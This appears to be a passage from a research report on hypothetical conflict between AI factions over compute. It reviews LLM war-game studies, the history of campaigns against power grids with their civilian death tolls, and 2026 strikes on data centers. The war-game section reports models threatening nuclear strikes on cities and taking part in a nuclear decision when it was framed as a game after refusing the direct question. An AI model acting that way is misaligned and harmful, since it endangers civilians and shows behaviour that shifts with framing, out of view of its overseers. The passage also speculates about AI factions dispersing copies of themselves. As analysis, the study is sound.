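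GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons into position to threatening the enemy's cities. This fits the idea that a faction expecting defeat has less reason to hold back. However, the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

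Payne also found that models reasoned about shifts in power much as Fearon's theory predicts. In every game between a rising power and a declining one, models argued for acting before the balance changed. But the models had been told in their instructions that the rising power was challenging the established one, and that backing down would speed the established power's decline, so they may simply have been following those instructions.

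In one scenario, which resembles a contest over compute, two countries compete for the last accessible deposits of minerals needed for advanced technology. Whichever controls more territory after 15 turns gets them all. In one of these games, Gemini threatened nuclear strikes on the other side's population centers rather than accept "a future of obsolescence". GPT-5.2 never threatened civilians in this way, even at high levels of escalation, and it described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets. How far a model escalates therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will attack.

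Other recent experiments suggest that a model's instructions strongly affect its behavior. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models in a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the prompt encouraged them to think in terms of coercion. They could escalate through military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance, but they could not order a strike.

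Human players also escalate in war games. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human players, and both the models and the people chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A model that escalates may therefore be doing roughly what a person would do in its place.

### What the games leave out

Researchers decide which targets a model can attack. Drinkall's list of targets includes a power facility but no data center or chip factory, so a model cannot choose between destroying a rival's machines and cutting off their electricity, the central choice in compute denial. Adding a data center might draw strikes away from the power facility or lead models to attack both.

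The models also have nothing at stake. They play governments, with goals that the researchers wrote, and the enemy is often another copy of the same model. If a model blacks out an enemy country in Drinkall's game, the computers running both sides stay on. This removes an AI faction's main reason to attack a power supply and its main reason to spare one it shares with its enemy. The researchers assign each model to a side, so the games don't test whether AI systems would form factions on their own.

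Models may choose differently if they know they are playing a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium". The researchers wrote the first nine rounds, and the model decides only the tenth. It can choose any level of pressure from doing nothing to a nuclear launch, and the enemy cannot retaliate. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Rivera and colleagues instead told their models that their actions would have real consequences. Neither method shows what a model would do if it controlled real weapons.

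A more useful experiment would make each side's compute depend on a simulated power grid. The models could attack the grid, attack each other's data centers or agree to share the electricity. Researchers could vary how much on-site generation each side had. If the theory is right, models should attack the grid less when both sides depend on it equally, and more when only the attacker has its own generators. The test would still be a simulation, but it would measure whether models choose to attack a grid that both sides use.

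## War record: campaigns against power grids and their civilian toll

The models in Drinkall's war games could black out a country without losing anything themselves. When governments have attacked power grids in real wars, they have risked aircraft and their reputations, and civilians have lost water as well as electricity. These campaigns are evidence about what an attacker gains from a blackout and how many civilians die as a result.

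Griffith, a US Air Force major, reviewed the American campaigns up to 1991 in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994). He found that planners had attacked electricity for four reasons: to lower civilian morale, to inflict more damage than the enemy's leaders would accept, to hamper military operations, and to slow weapons production. He concluded that only the last reason was sound, and only in a long war against a country that supplied itself.

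| Campaign | Main aim | Loss of power | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Second World War | Slow war production and lower morale (planned) | No systematic campaign | Postwar investigators called it a missed opportunity |
| North Korea, 1952 | Force an armistice | About 90% of output | Armistice 13 months later |
| North Vietnam, 1967 and 1972 | End support for the war in the South | 85 to 90% of generating capacity | Government and army ran on generators |
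| Iraq, 1991 | Paralyze the leadership and air defenses | About 97% of generating capacity | Military defeat, then a steep rise in child deaths |
| Serbia, 1999 | Force a withdrawal from Kosovo | Over 70% of supply, at first for less than a day | Serbia accepted terms a month later |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Break morale and force surrender | Over 80% of generation damaged or destroyed | No surrender |

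### Germany: the target that planners dropped

In the 1930s, instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School taught that a modern economy was so interdependent that losing a few key services would bring it down. They worked out the effects of a blackout on New York City and expected the public to prefer surrender to life without power. In August 1941, four former instructors wrote the first American plan for bombing Germany. They ranked electricity above every other target except the German air force, and estimated that destroying 50 power plants would remove about 40 percent of the country's generating capacity.

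By March 1943 electricity had fallen to thirteenth place among bombing targets in Germany. A new committee of analysts believed that German operators could easily move power from one region to another. Commanders also wanted quicker effects on the German armed forces because they were preparing an invasion. The Allies never attacked the German grid systematically.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded after the war that the analysts had been wrong. Germany had almost no spare power and a limited ability to move it around, so attacks on power plants would have seriously affected war production. Several German officials agreed, and one engineer claimed that such attacks would have ended the war two years sooner.

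Griffith is skeptical. The survey's own economists thought the Germans had overestimated how vulnerable their grid was. In November 1943 a power shortage equal to 8 percent of peak demand cut steel production by 20 percent, but Griffith found no evidence that it reduced weapons output, since manufacturers could draw on stocks. Factories also owned 42 percent of Germany's generating capacity, so destroying half of the public plants would have removed only about 29 percent of the total. Griffith doubts that bombers could have hit the factories' on-site plants without also destroying the factories. On-site generation at a data center might likewise draw an attack from the public grid to the site itself.

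Local power failures did little damage to public health in Germany. In the six places that the survey's medical team studied, there were 13.4 cases of dysentery per 100,000 people in 1938 and 12.9 in 1944. Most towns still got water by gravity or from emergency supplies arranged by the government, and health officials monitored its quality. Japan had much more dysentery and typhoid, including several epidemics, but death rates from these diseases stayed roughly constant throughout the war. Neither country lost its whole grid, so the figures are limited evidence of what a national blackout would do. They suggest that a working health service can prevent many of the deaths that might otherwise follow a breakdown in water supply.

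### North Korea and North Vietnam

American aircraft bombed a North Korean hydroelectric plant in September 1950 and then left the power system alone for almost two years. This was partly because General Douglas MacArthur expected to conquer the North, and the United States would have had to rebuild whatever it destroyed. The case fits the theoretical prediction that a faction will spare a grid it expects to use later. The restraint ended once the prospect of conquest was gone. By 1952 the front had stopped moving, armistice talks had stalled, and a costly campaign against North Korean supply lines had failed to force a settlement.

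Over four days starting June 23, 1952, American aircraft disabled 11 of North Korea's 13 generating facilities. The whole country lost power for two weeks, and irrigation pumps and rice mills stopped. Northeast China, which bought North Korean power, lost 23 percent of the electricity it needed that year, and 30 of its 51 most important industries missed their production targets. Griffith gives no estimate of civilian deaths. Chinese and Soviet technicians began repairs at once, and North Korean factories staggered their shifts and bought small generators. Most of the army's supplies came from abroad anyway, and the war went on for another 13 months.

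The campaign against North Vietnam had a similar result. By the end of May 1967, American bombing had destroyed 85 percent of the country's generating capacity. The government kept essential services running with about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations, and Soviet and Chinese aid replaced much of what its factories could no longer make. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded that the loss of power had damaged industry but had not reduced the country's ability to continue the war.

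North Vietnam needed very little electricity. Just before the last bombing campaign, in December 1972, its working power plants could produce 115 megawatts, far less than one large AI data center uses today. The bombing cut this to 29 megawatts. A few thousand small generators could keep a government and army running after such a loss, but they could not power an AI faction's many data centers.

### Iraq: from lost power to unsafe water

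Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had about 9,500 megawatts of generating capacity, nearly twice its peak demand. The American-led coalition attacked the power system to cut Iraq's leaders off from their forces and disable the country's radar. Some planners also hoped for a psychological effect on the public. During the 43-day war, 215 sorties, about 1 percent of the American total, reduced generating capacity to less than 300 megawatts and transmission capacity to a quarter of its former level.

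The military benefit is hard to measure. The US Department of Defense reported that the loss of power in the first days helped reduce Iraq's ability to respond to attacks. But Griffith, a prisoner in Baghdad, saw that two intelligence buildings still had electricity while most places had none. In one, his guards took him down to his cell by elevator. This is one man's experience, but it fits what happened in North Vietnam, where generators also shielded the leadership from power cuts.

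Ordinary Iraqis had no such protection. City water systems need electricity to pump water from rivers, treat it and keep the pipes pressurized. When the pressure drops, sewage can enter through cracks. Sewage works need electricity too, and without it they release untreated waste into the rivers that towns draw their water from.

Eighty-seven researchers documented the effects for the International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991). They visited Iraq's 30 largest cities in August and September 1991, about six months after the Gulf War fighting ended. By then, Iraqi engineers had used salvaged parts to restore electricity generation to about 3,500 megawatts, 68 percent of the 1990 peak. Yet only one of the 18 water treatment plants the team inspected was working at full capacity. Lack of power had stopped sewage treatment altogether in Baghdad and the south.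 In five of the seven provinces where the team studied tap water, more than 60 percent of people had none at home because the pressure was too low. Some drew water straight from rivers or dug down to the mains and pierced them. Of 158 samples of household drinking water, 106 were grossly contaminated with coliform bacteria, a sign of sewage.

Lost electricity was only part of the reason that unsafe water made Iraqis sick. The International Study Team blamed the poor state of water treatment mainly on a lack of spare parts and chlorine, and listed lack of power as a further constraint. Iraq struggled to import parts and chlorine because of the trade sanctions that the United Nations had imposed in August 1990. Wages bought less than 7 percent as much food as before the crisis, and government rations covered at best half of what people needed. Hunger makes a child more likely to die of diarrhea,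 which in turn worsens malnutrition. Hospitals lacked the fluids and antibiotics to treat diarrhea.

### How many Iraqis died

The best evidence on deaths comes from the same expedition. Its interviewers asked mothers in 9,034 households when each of their children was born and when any had died. From the answers, the International Study Team estimated that under-five mortality rose from 27.8 deaths per thousand live births in the first eight months of 1990 to 104.4 in the same months of 1991.

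Ascherio and colleagues published a fuller analysis, *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They surveyed 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households, chosen to represent the population, with 16,076 children born since January 1985, of whom 768 had died. Adjusted for age, the death rate after the war began was 3.2 times the rate before it (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7). They estimated that more than 46,900 additional children under five died between January and August 1991. The ratio implies that more than two thirds of the young children who died in those months would have lived at the earlier death rate.

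The death rate rose to 1.8 times its earlier level for babies in their first month and to 4.1 times for babies aged one month to a year. Many newborns die of problems at birth, while older babies are more exposed to bad water and poor food, so the difference fits a breakdown in water supply and a shortage of food equally well.

The regional differences make it less likely that the loss of electricity explains the whole rise. Bombing had shut down the national grid, but child mortality was 1.7 times its earlier level in Baghdad, 3.4 times in the south and 5.3 times in the north. After the war, the government suppressed rebellions in the north and south, driving huge numbers of people from their homes. Baghdad's water supply also recovered sooner. According to a second-hand account in Green Left's *Iraqi children pay for war* (1992), child deaths from diarrhea rose 5.6-fold and deaths from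 injuries fourfold. If the account is accurate, both disease and violence contributed to the increase.

Ascherio and colleagues attribute the additional deaths to the war and sanctions together, and do not estimate how many children would have lived if the coalition had spared the power stations. Nobody has measured the share caused by the loss of electricity, but even a tenth would be about 4,700 children.

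Other figures from the period differ partly because they measure different things. Beth Osborne Daponte, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, estimated in 1992 that about 100,000 Iraqis had died of disease after the war. Her figure covers all ages, so it is compatible with the estimate for young children. The Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), an advocacy organization, later gave a figure of 110,000 civilian deaths from the health effects of destroyed infrastructure, including 70,000 children under five. The highest figure in circulation was a forecast by a Harvard University team, which predicted in May 1991 that at least 170,000 children would die over the next year from the war's aftereffects (Los Angeles Times, *170,000 Iraqi Children Face Death, Health Study Finds*). That would be about 14,000 deaths a month, compared with the roughly 5,900 additional deaths a month that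 the household survey implies for January to August.

Griffith thought that estimates of deaths from the loss of electricity were much too high, and he criticized the figure of 70,000 used by William Arkin of Greenpeace. He objected that the researchers had interviewed households instead of counting hospital cases, and that they had ignored the return of electricity by the summer of 1991. Neither objection undermines the survey's count of deaths, because hospital records miss children who die at home, and the later return of power doesn't make a mother's report of a death less reliable. The grid's recovery does make it harder to blame lost electricity for deaths late in the period.

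Griffith also compared Iraq with wartime Japan. Among 18 million Iraqis, 70,000 deaths come to 388 per 100,000 people, which he called almost 20 times the Japanese rate in 1944. By his own figures, the Iraqi rate was only about 11 times as high, since dysentery and typhoid together killed about 35 in every 100,000 people in the Japanese cities. The comparison is also unequal because the Japanese figure covers only those two diseases, while the Iraqi figure covers deaths from any illness that followed the loss of power. His doubt that the loss of electricity alone could have caused so many deaths is better supported.

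Later doubts about Iraqi mortality data mostly concern a survey that the Iraqi government and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published in 1999, which implied a huge and lasting rise in child deaths under sanctions. Several surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and in 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 data. This charge does not apply to the 1991 interviewers, who worked without government supervision. A short peak in 1991 is also compatible with the post-2003 surveys, especially if they averaged deaths over several years. Still, those surveys are a reason to treat the figure of 46,900 as uncertain. *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* (1999), which drew on 22 field studies, reported no agreement about the size of the increase or its causes.

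### Serbia and the graphite bomb

During its 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO used graphite bombs, which scatter fine, conductive carbon fibers that cause short circuits without destroying much equipment. On May 2, these bombs cut off more than 70 percent of Serbia's power supply. Engineers restored it in less than 24 hours, and NATO attacked again on May 7. Later that month, NATO switched to explosives, which caused longer power and water outages. President Slobodan Milošević accepted terms on June 3.

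A one-day outage is much less dangerous than the months of shortage Iraq suffered. But a weapon that does little permanent damage can still cause a long blackout if the attacker keeps using it, and it can be combined with other weapons. In 1991 the US Navy disabled about 85 percent of Iraq's electricity supply with carbon fibers, the material used in graphite bombs, but coalition aircraft also destroyed power stations. The Iraqi death toll is therefore weak evidence of the harm graphite bombs do on their own. More countries may soon have these bombs. South Korea appears to have tested its own version by 2026, and North Korea claimed a test in April of that year.

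A faction that wanted to take over a grid would have a reason to disable it only temporarily. But a one-day blackout deprives an opponent of little compute, and backup generators could prevent even that loss. Many homes and some water pumps have no backup, so a brief blackout may do more harm to bystanders than to the targeted data centers.

### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid has lasted much longer than the earlier ones. On October 10, 2022, Russia fired 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones at Ukrainian cities and their energy supply. By November 19, nearly half of the grid was disabled and 10 million people had no electricity, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. In the first four years of the war, Russia launched about 12,700 drones and 2,900 missiles at energy infrastructure.

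Russia changed its targets as the campaign went on. In the first winter it mainly struck transformers and switchyards, which route power between lines. Ukrainian crews restored many of them quickly. In 2024 Russia concentrated on power stations, perhaps because they are harder to protect and take longer to repair. By May of that year it had damaged or occupied about 70 percent of Ukraine's thermal generating capacity. In 2026 it also tried to split the grid into separate parts to disrupt military supply and maintenance. Splitting a grid can cause shortages even where power stations survive, because regions with spare electricity can no longer send it to regions that need it.

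In August 2026 Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Russia had destroyed or damaged more than 80 percent of the country's power generation. Attacks the previous winter had cut output to 12 gigawatts. For comparison, the IEA had expected demand to peak at 18.5 gigawatts in the winter of 2024. Some of the worst documented outages came in July 2024, when blackouts in Kyiv lasted up to 16 hours.

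The attacks also cut off water and heat. One wave of missiles in October 2022 left about 80 percent of Kyiv's residents without running water. Nearly all of the city's residents rely on district heating, in which central plants pipe hot water to many buildings. By mid-2024, attacks had disabled 18 large plants that produce both heat and power, along with more than 800 boiler houses. In an apartment tower, a power cut can also stop the elevators and the pumps that bring water to the upper floors. More than half of neighboring Moldova also lost power after the strikes of November 23, 2022.

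The United Nations counted 77 people killed and 272 injured in these strikes up to November 25, 2022. The count covers less than two months of a campaign that has now lasted four years, and it excludes indirect deaths, such as those caused by unheated apartments or medical equipment losing power. To estimate those deaths, researchers would have to compare mortality in places with long and short outages while allowing for the fighting, the cold and the departure of millions of people. The Iraqi studies could use a simpler comparison because most Iraqi families stayed in the country and could answer questions about their children.

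Ukraine has had help that Iraq lacked. It can import up to 1,700 megawatts from the European Union, and its allies had given the energy sector about $2 billion in technical assistance by late 2024. Hospitals and water companies installed generators, and by early 2024 consumers had nearly 1,500 megawatts of their own solar panels. Industry also used half as much electricity as before, which left more for homes. A country under sanctions, or one whose neighbors had lost power in the same war, could not count on this much support.

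### Whether blackouts force an enemy to give in

The campaigns generally failed to force a surrender. North Korea held out for 13 months after it lost most of its electricity, and North Vietnam continued to support the war in the South. Britain's Ministry of Defence thought that Russia meant its attacks on Ukraine to demoralize the public and make the country's leaders capitulate, but Ukraine has not given in after four years. Griffith offers several reasons for such failures. Bombing lowers morale, but studies of the Second World War found that it made people apathetic and seldom turned them against their governments. Leaders have generators, and those who have staked their position on a war may fear backing down more than further damage.

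The attacks also had political consequences for the attackers. The British press and Labour Party protested against the 1952 raids, partly out of fear that they would end the armistice talks. In 1967 McGeorge Bundy advised President Johnson that further attacks on North Vietnam's electricity would be counterproductive at home and abroad. Griffith believed that the suffering in Iraq damaged world opinion of the United States more than the loss of electricity had damaged the Iraqi army. The International Criminal Court charged Russian officials with war crimes over the attacks in Ukraine.

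Serbia is the strongest evidence that blackouts can coerce a government. Stephen Hosmer, a RAND analyst, argued in 2001 that damage to infrastructure and the expectation of worse bombing were the main reasons Milošević settled. But Milošević had also lost Russia's diplomatic support and faced a possible ground invasion. The failures are also hard to interpret, because each campaign was part of a larger war and nobody can say exactly what the loss of electricity added. The record also leaves out cases in which a government gave way to the threat of a blackout, since no campaign followed.

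The evidence for attacking power grids is stronger when the aim is to reduce war production. Germany's power shortage in 1943 and the missed production targets in northeast China show that industry suffers when power is short. Griffith would support such attacks if the war was long, the enemy could not import what it needed, and its power came from a few poorly connected plants. Korea and Vietnam did not meet these conditions, since allies replaced lost production, and the Gulf War was too short for production to matter.

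### Attackers who do not want a surrender

An AI faction might only want its rival to stop computing. The political failures above would then be largely irrelevant, since a rival that refused to give in would still have lost its compute. The physical results would matter more. In North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq, attackers knocked out at least 85 percent of generating capacity, and in Iraq this took about 1 percent of American sorties.

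The military results may also be a poor guide to a war between AI factions. Grid attacks did little to armies because armies use little electricity. When Griffith wrote, the US Department of Defense used only about 1 percent of the country's electricity, and field units carried their own generators. Data centers use far more power for the work they do, and for an AI faction that work includes planning and directing the war. A blackout that an army could ignore might cripple a faction without on-site generation. A war over compute is therefore closer to the war of production in which Griffith thought attacking electricity made sense. The rival's ability to move its computing to another region would offset the damage, as imports did in Korea and Vietnam.

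Human attackers also held back for reasons that an AI faction might not share. American leaders approved an attack on a North Vietnamese hydroelectric plant in 1972 only when guided bombs made it possible to spare the dam. Griffith assumed that no government would risk a nuclear accident to cut off power in a limited war. Both judgments depended on concern about civilians or public opinion. A faction with neither concern would be restrained only by its own need for the grid and the people who run it.

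Most past campaigns also ended before the damage had its full effect. In Iraq the bombing stopped after six weeks and engineers could start repairs, though tens of thousands of children still died in the months that followed. An attacker seeking surrender has a reason to stop once the other side gives in, but one that wants to keep a rival's machines switched off has a reason to strike again whenever the power returns.

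## War record: attacks on data centers in 2026

In earlier wars, attackers could shut down an enemy's computers by cutting off their electricity. In 2026, governments at war began to bomb data centers. Iran struck Amazon sites in the Gulf, a strike hit a bank's data center in Tehran, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers. Although humans chose these targets and most of the buildings ran ordinary services such as banking and taxi apps, the attacks are the best evidence of what happens when an attacker targets computing power directly.

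Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were not the first on data centers in a war. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites Microsoft's 2022 statement that Ukrainian government data centers were among the first targets of Russia's cruise missiles. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless reported a belief that nobody had deliberately aimed air strikes at such buildings before. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense institute, makes a narrower claim that is consistent with the 2022 case. It describes Iran as the first to use physical force against the public cloud, meaning computing that a company rents out to many customers.

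CEOBS, which studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative estimate by NBC News of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, 2026. More attacks followed. Any such total depends on whether it includes repeated strikes on the same site and hits on telephone companies' offices.

| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Iran | Two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Fire, structural damage, loss of power, water damage |
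| March 11 | United States or Israel | Bank Sepah data center, Tehran | Disruption to banking |
| April 1 | Iran | Amazon facility in Bahrain | Fire and physical damage |
| July 21 | Iran | Amazon in Bahrain | Extensive damage visible from space |
| From September 23 | Russia | Data centers in Kyiv and elsewhere | Disrupted internet access for 100,000 households |
| October 8 to 18 | Ukraine | Three Yandex sites, one Sberbank site, one VK site | Failures in payments, transport and other services |
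| December 2 | Russia | Data center in Dnipro | Extent of damage unknown |

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, its drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third AWS data center. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran targeted the UAE sites, since it had hit other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely.

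The strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and set off fire suppression systems that caused water damage, according to an AWS notice described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Emergency crews at the UAE site cut off both the power and the generators to contain the fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). On-site generators cannot keep a data center running while firefighters need them switched off. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services went down in the region. Kahn lists outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software.

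Iran struck Bahrain again on Wednesday, April 1, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026), published two days later. Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, dates the initial attack there to April 30, but this must be wrong because The Tech Portal's *AWS cloud operations in Bahrain reportedly disrupted after Iran-linked strike* (2026) appeared on April 1. AWS had reported another disruption in Bahrain the week before, after drone activity, according to Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.

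AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, each with one or more data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The Bahrain region had three zones, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. After one zone was damaged in March, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most had done so before problems in a second zone made the whole region unavailable in April.

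On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS said that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to data that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss as permanent. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE but did not promise another update on Bahrain before early 2027. New servers cannot bring back a file whose only copy was destroyed, and an AI faction would have the same problem if its rival destroyed the only copy of a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

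Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on July 21. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the company's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Satellite images confirmed damage at two Amazon data centers but not their destruction, according to Thanh Niên's *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI*. The Bahrain region had been out of service since April and most customers had left, so the attack probably removed little working compute, though it may have ruined machines that Amazon could have put back into use.

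Data centers in Iran also came under attack. On March 11, a strike hit one that held salary data and was linked to the state-owned Bank Sepah, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. Thanh Niên attributes the attack to the American and Israeli side and reports disruption at the bank and related financial companies. Goldman says that the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes on its neighbors' sites, but does not name the data center.

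### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

On September 23, a Russian attack damaged a Kyiv data center that housed equipment for the internet provider UTELS. The attack disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households and affected the cloud service Fex.net, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). The hosting company MiroHost also lost its Kyiv data center that day.

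TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reported that another attack on Kyiv, on September 25, killed several people and injured seven, including a child. This is probably the attack described in Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*, which cites a BBC report that four people died near a data center in a business district. Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence used the site.

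Russia's Defense Ministry later announced many more strikes. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports that the targets in late September and early October included data centers that the ministry attributed to the telephone company Vodafone and the bank UkrSibbank. The ministry said that these sites processed intelligence or gave the Ukrainian army fast internet connections. In November it announced a strike on the server rooms of the company MKM Telecom, and Life.ru's *«Варяжский» удар* also mentions one on a B-Mobile data center in Kyiv. The latest strike, on December 2, hit a data center in Dnipro that the ministry said handled satellite images. These announcements show Russia's stated reasons, but the ministry has an obvious interest in describing civilian sites as military ones.

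The strikes have not taken Ukraine offline. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, told the Kyiv Independent that operators might go down for a couple of hours but that the internet would not disappear completely. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, thought that Russia would have to strike about a hundred sites continuously to have a serious effect.

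### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

Ukraine retaliated on October 8 with a drone strike on a data center in Sasovo that belongs to Yandex, sometimes called Russia's Google. A fire forced the whole site to shut down, which made one of Yandex's cloud zones completely unavailable, according to The Insider. Yandex told customers to move to other zones, but the outage also restricted the creation of new virtual machines and databases, which would have made moving harder for customers with no copy of their systems running elsewhere.

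A strike on Kaluga the next day disabled several modules of a data center that Yandex had called its most powerful in Russia. Yandex had designed the site for up to 63 megawatts, much less than the largest AI data centers use. Drones then hit a Yandex site in Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. Parts of Yandex's infrastructure were still recovering more than a week after the attacks began.

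Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, confirmed an October 14 attack on a data center it was still building and said its services were running normally. Like a strike on a chip factory, the attack could reduce only future computing power. The social media company VK also said its services still worked after an attack on October 18, but users reported disruptions. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, counts six October attacks on the 12 large data centers of these three companies, one more than the Kyiv Independent lists.

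The Yandex strikes are the closest of these cases to an attack on AI computing. The Sasovo site housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop and train AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, all three were in the data centers that Ukraine hit, and they run on Nvidia A100s, American chips that Russia will struggle to replace. Nobody outside Yandex seems to know how many survived. According to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, inferred that the damage was significant because two sites were still off in mid-October. He said that high worldwide demand and sanctions would make replacements hard to import. LB.ua expects repairs to take months and reports that advanced chips cost Russia several times as much when bought through other countries.

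Bendett thinks the strikes will significantly set back Russian AI development and may also slow military AI, which uses some of the same computing resources and civilian specialists. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the effect on the worldwide AI race is minimal because Russia was already years behind the United States and China. President Zelensky suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this, so it is weak evidence that losing compute disrupted automated operations.

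### Effects on civilians

Russians who had no part in the war lost many everyday services. On October 8 they had trouble reaching banks, shops, news sites and the website of Russian Railways. Later strikes disrupted payments and banking, and some people temporarily could not check their balances or transfer money, according to LB.ua. Because one data center can serve people in countries far from the war, taxi customers in Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Serbia also complained of problems with Yandex's app.

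The attacks directly killed few people compared with the grid campaigns. Four people died near the Kyiv data center, and Thanh Niên reports no deaths in the Yandex strikes. MiroHost's employees were in a shelter elsewhere when its building burned. Data centers need few staff, so an attack on one may kill hardly anyone if it stands apart from homes and offices. But many are near homes or offices, and CEOBS warns that pollution from damaged data centers is a poorly understood risk to people nearby.

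Accounts of the 2026 attacks document no deaths from the loss of digital services, but there may have been some. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, warned after the September strikes that people could die because a missile warning never reached their phones. Nobody would necessarily connect such a death with a data center. Still, many services came back within hours or days, and people can live without a taxi app or a delivery service much longer than without safe water. A war confined to server buildings would therefore probably kill far fewer people than one that destroyed the grid, at least while hospitals, water companies and emergency services could work without remote computers.

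### Spare capacity in other places

MiroHost lost a whole building, but only about one in 20 of its customers suffered. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian machines. The backup capacity was expensive. Oleksandr Olshansky, MiroHost's president, said it had in effect doubled the capacity available to the company.

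Russia's data centers are much more concentrated than Ukraine's. Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates that about 80 percent of them are in Moscow and the surrounding region, within reach of Ukrainian drones. Concentration in a few companies adds to the risk, because one company's cloud may run banking, transport and shopping services. Ukraine has more providers, and they are smaller, so Russia would have to hit more buildings to cause the same disruption. MiroHost and Yandex are not entirely comparable, since a hosting company can move websites abroad much more easily than Yandex can move a supercomputer.

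AWS had plenty of computing power outside the Gulf, but some of its customers had not arranged to use it. Most customers in Bahrain had a few weeks' warning and moved in time. The internet analyst Doug Madory told Stokel-Walker that cloud companies already offer ways to divide work between distant regions, but that many customers avoid them because of the added cost and complexity. The zones within one region protected customers against the failure of a building, but all of them were exposed to the same war.

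An AI faction that kept copies of itself in many countries would also need spare chips to run them. MiroHost could keep half of its capacity in reserve, but a faction racing its rival would be tempted to use every chip, and would then lose compute with each building that burned. Moving copies to rented machines might also make those machines, and other customers' data on them, targets.

### Hardening and dispersal

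Several governments and companies are trying to make data centers harder to destroy. The UAE is reconsidering its plans for a major AI data center project and may disperse the buildings, put some underground or make them blast-resistant, according to The Times of Israel. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, which was first conceived as a single campus of ten square miles. In Russia, the governor of Kemerovo, a mining region, proposed putting data centers in old open-pit mines and quarries. Ukraine's government decided in September to better protect its own sites. Yandex had hidden satellite images of its four cloud data centers on its maps, though nobody has established when or why, and this did not prevent the October strikes.

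Physical protection may have limited value. Olshansky told Stokel-Walker that no fire suppression system can cope with a direct hit, and that real protection would require building deep underground, which he considers unrealistic. Philip Wray, a property insurer whom Goldman interviewed, agrees that little can protect these buildings from bombs and drones. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, is a little more hopeful. He says screens around vulnerable equipment could reduce damage, and radar and cameras could give some warning. In most places, operators would still need legal permission to shoot down a drone.

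Rising insurance costs might push companies to build data centers elsewhere even if they never invest in stronger walls. Large countries such as the United States and China can put data centers far from a likely front line, which would help against short-range weapons. Distance would be a weaker defense in a war between AI factions that both had machines in the same countries. Splitting a data center into many smaller sites could move it closer to towns.

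### Why attackers chose the buildings

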